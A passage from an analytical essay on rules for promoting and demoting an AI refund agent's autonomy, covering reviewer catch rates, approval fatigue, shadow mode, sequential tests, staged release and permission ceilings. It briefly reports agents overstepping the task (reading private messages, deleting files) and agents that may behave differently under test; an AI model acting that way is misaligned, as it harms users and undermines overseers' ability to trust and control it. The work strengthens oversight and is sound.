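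| Errors the reviewers catch | Bound from a month with no incidents | Bound from a month with no rejections or corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 0.5% |
| 80% | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 1% | 1% |
| 28% | 0.7% | 1.8% |

If both logs are empty and every wrong payment is recorded as an incident, the bound is 0.5% whatever the reviewers' catch rate, because any error would have appeared in one log or the other. But people don't notice every wrong payment. If only one in five is recorded and the reviewers catch 28% of errors, the bound rises to 1.2%.

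Someone has to read the corrections to separate wrong refunds from changes that only soften a message's wording. If the reviewer catches 95% of wrong refunds, even three rejected refunds in 600 mean that the agent's error rate could be as high as 1.4%, nearly three times the shop's limit.

### How many errors reviewers catch

A catch rate of 95% is probably generous. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 programmers each used a coding agent to write six short functions. In two of the six, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks didn't reveal. The instructions had warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. The programmers fixed 28% of these defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. When they missed a defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. People who often delegated work to AI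 did no better than people who rarely did.

The researchers had hidden these defects on purpose, and the share fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the shop can't assume the figures apply to its own reviewers. The study also suggests that alertness fades quickly. Straight after a task where the code visibly failed, programmers caught 12 of 24 hidden defects. When a task with correct code came in between, they caught 1 of 11. Those 11 cases come from only six people, but if the effect is real, reviewers will be least alert when an agent rarely fails visibly.

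People without a software background also approve many actions that go beyond the task. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 34 of them approve or deny every action of a simulated assistant. They approved 96 of the 238 actions that went beyond the task, or 40%. Some of those were arguably welcome, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that call, they still approved 32%, including reading private messages and permanently deleting a work file. Nothing real was at stake, so they may have been less cautious than they would be with their own accounts.

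*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) reports that the human working with a team of AI agents detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the agents' errors in three experiments. The agents also caught errors themselves, perhaps before the human had a chance to, so these percentages don't exactly measure how well the human catches errors. The human was most useful for spotting results that made no physical sense.

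### Why an unedited approval may mean little

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more about how they respond when an agent asks for permission. How closely they examined a request depended on trust, time pressure and the importance of the task. Salerno's team warns designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may reflect fatigue.

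Sometimes the approver has little or no chance to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, some of them among those 80, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. A refund prompt that shows only a name and an amount has the same defect, since the reviewer can't tell whether the policy covers the order.

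A clearer display may not be enough to make people more accurate when they check an agent's work. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but it didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a draft framework in which an agent counts as supervised only if the approval log shows that people take time, sometimes edit and sometimes refuse. If the log shows reflexive acceptance, the agent belongs in the next autonomy tier, whatever its software settings require, because it has in effect been promoted without anyone deciding to promote it.

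Review times are the easiest warning sign to collect. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and for complex cases that take no longer than simple ones. Five seconds is too little time to open an order, so if reviewers spent less than that on 400 of the shop's 600 approvals, a careful team would count only the other 200. If those 200 were all clean and their reviewers caught every error, the upper bound would rise from 0.5% to 1.5%. Hsu's team also suggests planting errors to measure the catch rate directly.

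### PagerDuty's evidence for automatic merging

PagerDuty's *Before AI Ships Code, Show Me the Receipts* (2026) describes how the company, which makes software for handling outages, is trying to turn approvals into a rule for giving agents more permissions. PagerDuty wants to know which code changes its agents could ship without human review. Its engineers analysed a few thousand pull requests (proposed code changes) from the previous six months and defined ten categories of work, ordered by typical risk, from documentation and configuration up to new features and changes to database structure.

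Two changes in the same category can have very different consequences, so each also gets an impact tier from one to five. The tier reflects how far the change reaches and how hard it would be to undo. A tier-five change might affect one file, while a tier-one change might span several services. The categories and tiers make 50 groups. Before work begins, one AI classifier uses the ticket and the agent's plan to assign the change to a group, so that risky work can get extra oversight. A second classifier checks the assignment against the finished code. The company compares its classifiers' labels with labels assigned by people.

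To see what was worth automating, the engineers estimated working time from the pattern of code commits. About 97% of the pull requests took less than a day of active work, and more than half took less than an hour. The estimate leaves out research and discussion, so the true times are longer.

For each group, PagerDuty tracks the changeless approval rate, the share of the agent's pull requests that a person approved without asking for revisions. A group becomes eligible for automatic approval when it has enough examples and its rate stays above a threshold. Work that no policy covers still goes to a person. The company acknowledges that a reviewer could approve code without revisions because it is excellent or because they barely looked at it, and that later fixes and production failures only partly help distinguish the two.

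The company gives no thresholds or minimum counts. If an agent had written 3,000 pull requests, spread evenly across fifty groups, each group would hold 60. Even if the reviewers missed nothing, 60 clean approvals would give an upper bound of 4.9% on the error rate. Teams can apply one rule to several groups at once, which gives them more examples but can hide a weak group among strong ones.

Once a group of changes merges automatically, people stop approving them, so there is no new approval data for that group. PagerDuty would then rely on reversals, follow-up fixes, failed deployments and incidents. It also plans to send a sample of the automatically merged changes to human reviewers. For the refund agent, checking a random 10% of refunds would cost $4 of the $40 saved each day. If the error rate jumped to 5%, careful reviewers would take ten days on average to find the first wrong refund,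 and the agent would have issued about ten by then.

The engineers also worry about selection bias. Early users of the agent tend to believe in it, forgive its mistakes and interpret doubtful results in its favour, so its approval rate may be higher among them than it would be across the company. Periodically returning a group to full human review would test this. When an agent's code is approved more often, the engineers also don't know why, since the code may be easier to review without having fewer errors.

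As of July 2026, the system classified work and collected data but did not make merge decisions, and the company had not decided how automatic merges would fit in with manual ones. The plan is carefully designed, but there are no results yet on whether groups that pass the rule stay reliable once people stop checking. Leadership, not the software, would decide when to withdraw permission.

### How oversight changes as people gain experience

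People also change how they supervise an agent even when its permissions stay the same. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites measurements by Anthropic in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often but interrupted the agent more often too. They seem to move from checking each action to intervening when something looks wrong.

Relying on staff to interrupt the agent may work just as well for a coding task that runs for an hour, but it works badly for refunds because the money has gone by the time anyone interrupts. If the shop expects staff to take over when the agent asks for help, it also needs evidence about those handovers, which a month of approvals doesn't provide. Hsu and colleagues would measure how long people take to respond and to regain control, and what the agent does in the meantime.

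### New powers bring untested failures

Suppose the shop wants the agent to cancel orders as well as refund them. The agent has never cancelled one, so its 600 clean refunds give no upper bound on how often it will cancel the wrong order. The two permissions can also cause errors in combination. If the shop's software automatically refunds a cancelled order, an agent that cancels an order and then refunds it pays the customer twice.

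Removing the approver can expose new failures even if the agent has the same tools and makes the same requests. If the payment system is slow to respond, the agent may submit the same refund twice. An approver who sees both requests will probably approve only one, but without an approver both payments go out.

Hsu and colleagues list changes that would ordinarily void a claim about an agent's reliability, including adding a more consequential kind of action and removing a critical control. An approver who checks every payment is surely a critical control, so under this framework a promotion that removes the approver voids the old claim. The team would need evidence about the next level before granting it, and can get some from simulation, shadow mode and limited grants of the new permissions.

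The shop can run thousands of simulated cancellations overnight, with slow payment systems and confused customers, and nobody loses money. But simulated customers may be too easy to serve. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 AI models playing customers with 451 real people on tasks from τ-bench. Agents had higher success rates with the simulated customers, which also gave uniformly positive feedback where real people expressed dissatisfaction. A high pass rate in simulation is therefore weak evidence about live use, though failures are still worth investigating.

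*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) defines **shadow mode** as running the agent on real inputs while software blocks anything that would affect the outside world. Shop staff would decide each refund without seeing the agent's choice, so they couldn't approve it without checking it. The log would record what the agent would have done.

If staff get 1% of refunds wrong and the agent gets 0.5% wrong, independently, they will disagree on about nine refunds in 600. Someone has to work out who was right in each case, because counting every disagreement against the agent would triple its apparent error rate. Comparing their decisions doesn't reveal mistakes that both make in the same way. The shop also saves nothing on labour during the trial.

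GitHub's *Safe Rollout*, a guide for automated workflows, distinguishes two practices that people often call shadow mode. In staged mode, the workflow only shows what it would do. In shadow evaluation, it performs real writes on a safe copy. Staged mode is enough for judging decisions, but only real writes can reveal errors such as the duplicate payment. GitHub also advises teams to save each prediction when the workflow makes it and to record who made any later correction, because not every edit means the workflow was wrong.

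A team should set the conditions for leaving shadow mode before it looks at the results. In *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), the people deciding whether to switch on a monitor for a live agent had also built it, so the paper sets three conditions in advance: no recurring pattern of false alarms, either a confirmed detection or a period with no alarms, and a sustainable cost. Allowing a period with no alarms is reasonable for a monitor that the team can switch off again in seconds, but it would be too weak for an agent that sends money. Medicine has long used a similar stage, the silent trial, but a review found huge variation in how clinics run these trials and no clear guidelines, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

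The shop could let the agent issue refunds of up to $20 without approval. This would show how the agent handles the real payment system and real customers, including retries and complaints, while keeping each loss small. It would show less about how the agent handles $500 refunds, which may involve more complicated orders and attract more fraud.

| Method | What it tests well | What it can miss |
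|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Rare conditions and new tools, in large numbers | Behaviour of real customers |
| Shadow mode | Decisions on real requests | Whatever happens after the agent acts |
| Limited grant | The whole process, with real consequences | Failures outside the limit |

Each method covers part of what the others miss, so it makes sense to use them in order of risk. *MetaRoute-Bench* (2026) recommends replaying old requests, then running in shadow mode, then doing low-risk tasks under hard limits, and finally running a randomised comparison if the organisation can manage one. The appropriate size of the last step depends on the criteria the team combines.

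### When a change resets the record

Littlewood's advice to treat repaired software as new also applies to any other change that could alter the agent's behaviour. The team's record with earlier changes helps only a little. If 5% of them introduced a new fault, the team's starting estimate is a 5% chance that the latest one did too. Littlewood sees no good way to become highly confident in a particular change except to run the software for a long time afterwards.

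The rule is hard for AI agents to meet. If the shop changes the model or prompt every month, the refund agent completes its 598 clean refunds on the day the shop replaces it. If the shop edits the prompt every week, no version handles more than 140 refunds, and a clean week gives an upper bound of 2.1% on the failure rate.

The rule could make the agent less safe, because a team that loses the agent's record with every change has a reason to postpone repairs. It might also keep a model with known weaknesses because a better one would have to build a new record.

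Hsu and colleagues distinguish between changes that void a claim, changes that require partial retesting and changes that don't affect it. For the refund agent, a new background colour on the shop's website doesn't affect the claim, while a new model that could behave differently voids it. Prompt edits are harder to classify because even a small one can raise or lower reliability. A cautious team would therefore assume that a change matters if it alters anything the agent reads or can do.

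### Reusing evidence after the context changes

Discarding the whole record seems wasteful when only the agent's surroundings have changed. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) works out how much of the old record a cautious assessor can keep. Its example is a self-driving car that has driven through winter without a failure and will now drive in the same city in summer.

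They use conservative Bayesian inference, so the results are meant to be minimums. In the example, the assessor believes three things before seeing any driving:

- an 80% chance that the car fails in at most one winter scenario in 10,000
- an 80% chance of the same for summer
- a 90% chance that its failure rate is no higher in summer than in winter

The last belief is based on data showing that adverse scenarios, such as rain or poor visibility, make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving. The assessor wants to know how confident to be that the car fails in fewer than one in 1,000 summer scenarios.

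The paper gives a confidence of 84.4% after 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter record. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises this to 89.9%. By the paper's estimate, those 1,000 winter scenarios count for about as much as 120 summer ones, and each further winter scenario adds less.

The two percentages look too high to be minimums. The assumptions allow an 80% chance that the summer failure rate is exactly one in 10,000 and a 20% chance that it is just above one in 1,000. With those starting beliefs, 200 clean summer scenarios give only 82.7% confidence, and adding the winter record may raise that to only 84.7%. About 160 more clean summer scenarios would produce the same gain, so the conclusion that old evidence counts for much less than new evidence still holds.

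At the paper's rate, a 50-day record of 1,000 refunds would replace six days of new refunds. The rate depends on the beliefs, so the shop would need to calculate its own. More importantly, to use the method, the shop needs a reason to think that the new context is no worse than the old one. It might have one when it opens a second website that sells simpler products, but its case would be much weaker when it removes the approver or adds a tool, because those changes create new ways to fail.

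The calculation also assumes that the car itself hasn't changed. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work, so their result doesn't show how much of an agent's record still applies after its model or prompt changes.

### Accepting updates through fresh tests

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) describes a scheme for agents that propose changes to their own prompts, memory or tools, but a team could also apply it to changes that people make. The scheme tests whether the new version is at least nearly as good as one the team already trusts, rather than carrying the old record forward.

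The team first freezes the new version so that nobody can adjust it during the test, then runs it and the old version on the same fresh tasks. The new version has to improve on at least one chosen goal by a margin set in advance. It also has to pass non-inferiority tests, which check that no ability the team wants to protect has worsened by more than a set tolerance. In each case, the lower bound on the difference between the versions has to clear the threshold. Mandatory checks, such as limits on which tools the agent can use, apply regardless of the scores. A version that passes everything still goes through a limited release before it becomes permanent.

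The team compares the protected abilities with those of a fixed reference version, not last month's, to prevent small losses from adding up. If each monthly version could be 0.1 percentage points worse than the one before, five updates could add 0.5 points to the failure rate, which is the shop's entire limit. When the reference becomes outdated, the team has to test the new reference against the old one and add any loss it accepts to a running total.

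Lonkar also accounts for the possibility that the grader favours the new version, perhaps because that version writes more persuasively. For every proposed update, the team takes another fresh sample and compares the grader's verdicts with those of a more trusted procedure, such as a panel of people. The team then subtracts the possible bias from the result.

This takes a lot of data. In Lonkar's planning example, the first update needs 84,564 tasks for each ability tested, with 16,913 for the comparison and 67,651 for checking the grader. The shop would take more than 11 years to receive that many refund requests. The tenth update needs 158,247 tasks, because the scheme divides a 5% chance of error among all the updates a team will ever test, and later updates get a smaller share. These counts assume the new version clears its threshold by ten percentage points. A margin of 0.2 points would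 matter to the shop, but the formula requires 2,500 times as many tasks for it. The formula is conservative by design, and other methods may need fewer tasks. Lonkar recommends separate hard limits for rare catastrophic failures.

The scheme has been tried only in a simulation with invented scores. Each of 3,000 simulated campaigns tested ten updates, some helpful and some harmful. When the grader overrated updates by 25 points, a rule without the bias check accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 campaigns, while the full scheme accepted none. But with samples of 5,000, the full scheme accepted only 53% to 76% of the helpful updates. When the sample for checking the grader didn't resemble the main test, the full scheme accepted a harmful update in every campaign.

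A shop could run a similar paired comparison at much lower cost. Suppose the old version has handled 1,200 refunds without a failure, which puts its failure rate below 0.25%. The shop replays 1,200 other requests through both versions, and people check only those where the two decisions differ. If 2% differ, they have 24 to check. If they find no case where the new version was wrong and the old one was right, the new version's added failures are also below 0.25%, which keeps the total within the 0.5% limit. The confidence that both bounds hold may be only 90%, and the replay has to resemble live use. But the shop could run this comparison overnight for every monthly update, as long as the update gives the agent no new powers.

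## Combining the criteria into a promotion rule

A team following a promotion rule can still promote an agent that fails too often or hold back one that is good enough. Both errors cost the refund shop money. If the shop promotes an agent that gets 2% of refunds wrong, it loses $8 per refund to errors and saves $2 on review, for a net loss of $120 a day. If an agent gets only 0.1% wrong, the shop gives up $32 a day in savings for as long as a person approves every refund.

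A stricter rule reduces the first error and increases the second. But even with the standard fixed at 0.5% and 95% confidence, the shop can choose between plans that treat good agents very differently:

| Plan | Time at 20 refunds a day | Chance that a 0.1% agent passes | Chance that a 0.3% agent passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures in 598 refunds | 30 days | 55% | 17% |
| At most one in about 950 | 48 days | 75% | 22% |
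| At most two in about 1,260 | 63 days | 87% | 27% |

An agent that fails exactly 0.5% of the time has a 5% chance of passing any one of these plans. The longer plans delay promotion but are worth the wait if the agent will be in use for long. If each agent gets only one try at the test, an agent that fails 0.1% of the time would save the shop an average of about $5,900 over the first year under the shortest plan and about $8,400 under the longest.

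An agent that fails 0.3% of the time would save the shop $16 a day, but none of the plans gives it a good chance of passing. To raise that chance to 80%, the shop would need a plan that covers about 6,300 refunds and allows up to 22 failures, which would take more than ten months.

### Checking the tally every day

Few teams would wait 63 days without looking at the results. Suppose the shop promotes the agent as soon as it satisfies any of the three plans. An agent at the 0.5% limit then has a 9% chance of promotion instead of 5%, because it gets two more tries if it misses the first target. More targets would raise that chance further. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) compares this repeated checking to p-hacking, in which a researcher keeps analysing data until something looks significant.

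Wald (1945), in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, described a way to check the evidence after every case. The investigator chooses the acceptable risk of each type of error in advance, then collects cases until the evidence is strong enough to decide.

For the refund agent, the test compares a failure rate of 0.5%, which the shop wants to reject, with one of 0.1%, which it wants to accept. The test starts a running score at 1 and, after each refund, multiplies it by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that outcome at a 0.1% failure rate divided by its probability at 0.5%. A clean refund multiplies the score by 0.999/0.995, or about 1.004, and a wrong refund by 0.001/0.005, or one fifth.

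If the agent's true failure rate is 0.5%, the next refund leaves the score unchanged on average, like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts such a game with $1 has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, a result known as Ville's inequality. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) uses it to justify stopping whenever such a score exceeds 1/*α*, which keeps the risk of a false positive at or below *α* however often someone checks. With *α* at 5%, the shop promotes the agent when its score reaches 20.

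To be promoted, the agent needs 747 clean refunds, plus another 401 for each wrong one. The shop can also end the trial if the score falls to 0.1, which happens after two wrong refunds in the first 230 or three in the first 630. With both limits in place, an agent that gets 0.5% of refunds wrong has just under a 5% chance of promotion. The chance is 32% for an agent with a 0.3% error rate and 94% for one with a 0.1% error rate. The 0.1% agent takes about eight weeks on average to get a decision, slightly less than the longest fixed plan. A 2% agent usually fails within a week. The main drawback is that an agent with a perfect record needs 747 refunds instead of 598, which takes about seven more days.

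Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same error rates as the sequential probability ratio test needs fewer observations on average, provided the true rate is one of the two being compared. The guarantee on error rates also held in simulation. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) ran 8,000 simulated agents exactly at the limit through up to 500 tasks each, using six versions of a similar test. In the worst version, 4.7% of the agents passed.

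A team that wants a figure on its dashboard instead of a verdict can use a confidence sequence. *Design-Based Confidence Sequences* (2022) defines this as a series of confidence sets that has at least a 95% chance of containing the true value at every step. With the same score, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.5% after 747 clean refunds and 0.2% after 3,000. If the sample size had been fixed at 3,000 in advance, the bound would be 0.1%. Neither method helps if the refunds aren't independent or the checks miss failures.

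### Letting exposure grow in stages

The shop could give the agent more freedom a little at a time. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes why developers of driverless cars need a similar approach. They can resolve their uncertainty about safety only through large-scale use, which is hard to justify because of that uncertainty.

Aircraft makers face a similar problem. All the aircraft of one type may make 100 million to a billion flights, while flight tests before certification might provide only 1,000. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, argue that certifiers initially need confidence only in the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. Those months then provide evidence for the next six, with a larger fleet. If *P* is the probability that the software has no serious fault, and *q* is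 its failure rate per flight if it has one, the chance of *n* flights without a failure is

*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ

Only the second term shrinks as the number of flights grows, and a record of clean flights makes a high *q* less plausible. Rushby and colleagues offered this as an explanation of how certification already works and proposed experiments to test it.

How large each stage can be depends heavily on what the team assumed about the failure rate at the start. Under Laplace's assumption that every failure rate was equally likely beforehand, a stage as large as all past use has only about an even chance of finishing without a failure. For a 90% chance, the next stage can be only about a ninth as large as all past use. After 598 clean refunds, that is 66 refunds, or three days of work.

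At that pace, the shop would need 22 stages to reach ten times its original exposure, and the chance of getting there without a failure would be about 10%, the same as in a single step. Staging lets the shop stop after a failure before it has committed to the remaining refunds, but it doesn't make a failure less likely over the same number of refunds.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, calculate how much larger the stages can be if the team starts with some confidence that the system has no relevant fault. The table gives the starting confidence needed in the worst case:

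| Next stage, compared with all past use | To be 90% confident of no mishap | To be 95% confident of no mishap |
|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 52% | 72% |
| Equal | 67% | 82% |
| 3 times as large | 80% | 90% |
| 10 times as large | 86% | 93% |

A team that wants to take very large steps has to be almost as confident in the system's reliability before it starts as it will be at the end. A growing fleet also reaches the mileage limit of each stage sooner. If vehicles enter service at a constant rate, permission to drive another five times the mileage so far lasts only about 1.45 times as long as the fleet has already been operating.

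The first uses in a staged release can provide especially valuable evidence of reliability. Strigini (2025) considers a system that someone believes has a 90% chance of being the kind that fails once in 10 million missions and a 10% chance of being the kind that fails once in 100. The risk of failure on the next mission is about one in 1,000, almost all of it from the chance that the system has the higher failure rate. After 500 clean missions, the risk falls to about seven in a million, because a system that failed once in 100 missions would probably have failed by then.

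This method isn't suitable for ordinary refund errors, because a single mishap destroys all the confidence built up so far, and even an agent with a 0.1% error rate gets a refund wrong every 50 days on average. Bishop and colleagues say their model suits systems that shouldn't have any mishaps, or the early use of systems that should rarely have them. A more general formula from Salako and Muhammad can account for past failures and allow a set number of future ones. For the shop, the sequential test is better for ordinary errors, and stages are better for failures it expects never to see, such as sending a refund to a stranger's card.

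### Requiring, averaging or substituting

The shop also has to decide how to combine its count of clean runs, evaluation score and time without incidents. If it averages them, a good result on one can hide a bad result on another. An agent might score 100 on the evaluation, 100 for a month without incidents and 95 for the share of live refunds that staff found correct. Its average would be about 98, even though it gets one refund in 20 wrong. AWS added a safety floor to its average to limit this problem.

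Promoting an agent for meeting any one criterion is worse. If an agent just over the limit has a 5% chance of passing each of three independent tests, it has a 14% chance of passing at least one. A team in a hurry would also choose the easiest test, probably the one that requires only an empty incident log.

Requiring an agent to pass all three tests keeps out more bad agents than requiring only one or two, but it also rejects more good ones. If a good agent has a 90% chance of passing each test, and the results are independent, it has a 73% chance of passing all three. The shop can avoid rejecting many of these good agents by using each test for what it measures best, instead of using all three to show that the failure rate is below 0.5%.

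| Criterion | What it can miss | What can cover the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Clean live runs | Errors that reviewers overlook, and rare, costly cases | Evaluation tasks with known answers that include those cases |
| Evaluation score | Requests nobody thought to test, and agents that behave differently in tests | Clean runs on real requests |
| Incident-free time | Failures nobody reported, and actions the agent rarely takes | Audits, a count of each action and evaluation tasks |

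Time in production covers month-ends, outages and late complaints, which clean runs and evaluation pass rates can miss. *A-CPES* (2026), a framework for agents that help run energy systems, requires evidence from rare operating conditions for promotion, rather than accumulated running hours. That seems too strict for refunds, where ordinary errors cost money every week, but the shop would learn little about outages from another 100 routine refunds.

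No combination of these criteria can detect a mistake shared by the agent and the people who check its work. For example, if the agent, the reviewers and the person who wrote the answer key all misread a refund policy in the same way, the runs look clean, the evaluation pass rate is high and nobody records an incident.

It is reasonable to substitute one set of runs for another when both measure the same failure rate. The sequential test lets the shop multiply scores from separate data. A replay of 401 recent requests without a failure gives a score of 5, and 346 clean live refunds give a score of 4, for a combined score of 20. The replay has to use the same configuration, mix of requests and standard of checking as the live runs, so an evaluation with extra gift card cases wouldn't qualify.

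Combining different kinds of evidence helps less than people expect. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini considered software that came from a company with a successful history and had also passed a long test without failing. They concluded that the two pieces of evidence together should make an assessor more confident than either one alone, but not dramatically so.

### Promoting slowly and demoting quickly

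The costs explain why demotion should usually be faster than promotion. Suppose the agent is either good, with a failure rate of 0.1%, or broken, with a rate of 5%. Letting a broken agent work alone loses the shop $360 a day, while putting a good one back under approval loses $32. Approval is therefore the better choice when the chance that the agent is broken exceeds about 8%.

The shop uses the same 8% threshold for promotion and demotion, but reaches it much faster after wrong refunds than after clean ones. A wrong refund is 50 times as likely from the broken agent as from the good one, while a clean refund is only about 5% more likely from the good one. It therefore takes about 78 clean refunds to outweigh one wrong refund.

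Demoting the agent after every failure also has a drawback, because a good agent would lose its permissions every 50 days on average. If the shop waited for two wrong refunds within 100 and found every error, a good agent would be demoted about once every 19 months. However, a broken agent would handle an average of 40 refunds before being demoted, instead of 20.

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) also uses a rate so that ordinary errors don't move an agent back and forth between levels. A person must authorise every promotion, while software demotes the agent automatically if people correct too much of its work. Promotions are judged on separate blocks of outputs, so one good week can't count twice. But to be promoted, an agent must also have a lower correction rate than it had three blocks earlier. An agent that never needed a correction couldn't meet this condition, because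 its rate can't fall below zero. The paper's pilot measured the agent's output quality and didn't test the promotion rule.

The shop should base demotion only on recent work, not on the running score from the promotion test. After a year of clean refunds, the agent would have to get 18 wrong to cancel out the score it had built up.

Demotion also has to apply to actions already under way. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives the example of a trading order approved and queued just before the agent's limit is reduced. Software that treats the order as already approved will execute it under permissions the agent no longer has. In Shajari's design, every approval has a version number, and a gateway rejects the order if the agent's permissions have changed since. The shop needs the same check on queued refunds.

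Shajari also treats permissions as several separate limits instead of one level. After a problem with gift cards, the shop could require approval again only for gift card refunds. A change in conditions can justify reducing permissions even if the agent hasn't changed. In Shajari's example, a trading agent loses permissions during a market disruption because its tests were based on calmer conditions. These ideas have had only limited testing, with a simulated broker.

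**Automatic or human decisions.** Waiting over a weekend for a manager to demote a broken agent would cost the shop $720, while delaying a good agent's promotion by two days costs $64, so it makes sense to automate demotion and leave promotion to a person, who can consider factors that weren't measured. PagerDuty's plan instead leaves withdrawal to its leadership, which is safer against false alarms but slower. *Soei* (2026), a framework for coding agents, demotes an agent automatically when repeated tests or live evidence push a metric past its threshold, for example after a model upgrade.

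Automatic demotion works only if people can take over. *A-CPES* therefore requires regular drills at its two highest levels of autonomy, in which operators remove the agent and measure whether staff can do the work in the original time. Staff can lose the skill during long periods without trouble, and the agent's own metrics would not show that loss.

The shop should write down its thresholds before it sees any results, since choosing a plan afterwards raised the 5% risk to 9%. It can still correct a bad threshold, but only for the next trial. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for clear criteria for releasing, updating and withdrawing agents, so the same document should include the thresholds for demotion.

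Weber and Taneja keep a record for each skill, and *Soei* keeps one for each class of task, so a good record on refunds can't earn an agent permission to delete accounts. But if the shop kept separate counts for five equally common reasons for a refund, each count would take 187 days to reach 747. The shop should keep separate records for actions that use different tools or have very different consequences, and use the evaluation to look for weaknesses within each group.

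### Should some permissions ignore the record?

Some people think permissions shouldn't depend on an agent's record at all. TinyFish, an agent vendor, argues that an agent can act alone where mistakes would be small, quickly noticed and easy to reverse, but should need approval elsewhere. TinyFish wants these boundaries to be permanent, because a destructive action does the same damage however experienced the agent is. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) similarly bases autonomy on how much accountability an organisation is willing to accept. It contrasts committing code, which people can reverse, with sending commands to a chemical plant.

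The best argument for this view is that records are least informative where the stakes are highest. The shop would need eleven and a half years to show that its agent gets fewer than 0.5% of account deletions wrong. By then, it would have replaced the model many times. But it's already clear that a deleted account is hard to restore, and a model update won't change that. Attackers can also make an agent with an excellent record fail, but they can't use it to get money out of a payment system it has no access to.

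This argument is convincing for account deletions, but less so for refunds. Refunds are equally hard to reverse whether the agent's error rate is 0.1% or 5%, but mistakes cost an average of 40 cents per refund at the lower rate and $20 at the higher one. A policy that ignores the record has to treat both agents alike. Always requiring approval costs the shop $14,600 a year in review, about $11,700 of which is wasted if the agent has the 0.1% error rate. Never requiring approval loses the shop about $131,000 a year if the agent has the 5% rate.

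Permanent review may also protect the shop less than it seems to, because reviewers miss many errors and may pay even less attention when they rarely see one.

Actions too rare to build an informative record are also cheap to review. For example, checking every account deletion costs the shop about $104 a year. The difficult actions are frequent and very costly to get wrong. If a wrong refund cost $20,000, the shop would need four years of clean refunds before it could remove the reviewer. It would do better to limit the possible damage by capping refunds or holding each payment for a day so that someone can cancel it.

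I would therefore limit an agent's permissions according to the possible consequences of its actions, and use its record to decide how many permissions it gets within that limit. Shajari's design has such a limit, set by the person or organisation responsible for the agent, and no amount of good evidence can raise it.

### A complete rule for the refund agent

The shop could write its rule like this, for one configuration handling requests from the English-language help page:

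| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Ceiling | The agent can refund only the card that paid, never more than the order cost, and at most $500. A person approves anything else, including every account deletion. |
| Evaluation | At most one failure on 200 recent requests, and no severe failures on 100 costly or hostile cases with five attempts at each. |
| Live count | Staff check every decision, including refusals. The agent needs 934 clean decisions, plus 502 for each wrong one. The trial ends after two wrong decisions in the first 287 or three in the first 790. |
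| Reviewers | Staff catch at least 28 of 30 planted errors. |
| Time | The trial lasts at least 60 days and includes two month-ends and a payment outage, which the shop can simulate. |
| Release | The agent handles five requests a day alone for 30 days, then ten a day for 30 days, and staff check each one the next morning. It then handles up to 30 a day, and staff check a random 10%. |
| Suspension | If anyone finds a wrong decision, software restores approval and blocks queued payments until a named person has found the cause. |
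| Demotion | After a severe failure, or two wrong decisions within 30 days, the agent starts a new live count. |
| Authority | The head of customer service signs each promotion, which expires after six months unless renewed. |

The live count is a quarter higher than the 747 and 401 above because reviewers may miss errors. Catching 28 of 30 planted errors gives 95% confidence that they catch at least about 80% of errors of that kind.

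An agent with a 0.1% error rate has a 98% chance of passing the 200-request part of the evaluation and about a 94% chance of passing the live count. The count takes about ten weeks on average, so the agent would work alone on nearly all requests after a little over four months. It would then save the shop about $28 a day, or roughly $10,000 a year, compared with full review, after paying for errors and audits. That saving is enough to justify the rule, but not a much more elaborate one.

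Suppose the shop eventually finds about 27% of wrong refunds through audits and complaints. A good agent would then be suspended about twice a year. If the agent broke and started getting 5% of refunds wrong, and complaints arrived promptly, the shop would find the first error after about four days on average. By then it would have lost about $1,500.

The rule would still hold back about two thirds of agents that fail 0.3% of the time, even though promoting them would save money. It could also promote an agent that wouldn't save money. The 10% audit costs $4 a day, which lowers the break-even failure rate from 0.5% to 0.45% if reviewers would have caught every error. The 95% confidence in the live count also depends on the estimate of the reviewers' catch rate, which has its own 5% risk of error, so the confidence that both are right may be only 90%.

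The staged release gives limited evidence about failures that happen only without an approver, such as duplicate payments. After 450 clean refunds in the two stages, such failures could still affect 0.67% of refunds, which is above the shop's limit. By Bishop and colleagues' calculation, the shop has to start out about 77% sure that the agent and its software have no such fault if it is to be 90% confident that the second stage will pass without a failure of this kind. The shop could lengthen the stages, but every extra month of full checking delays the savings.

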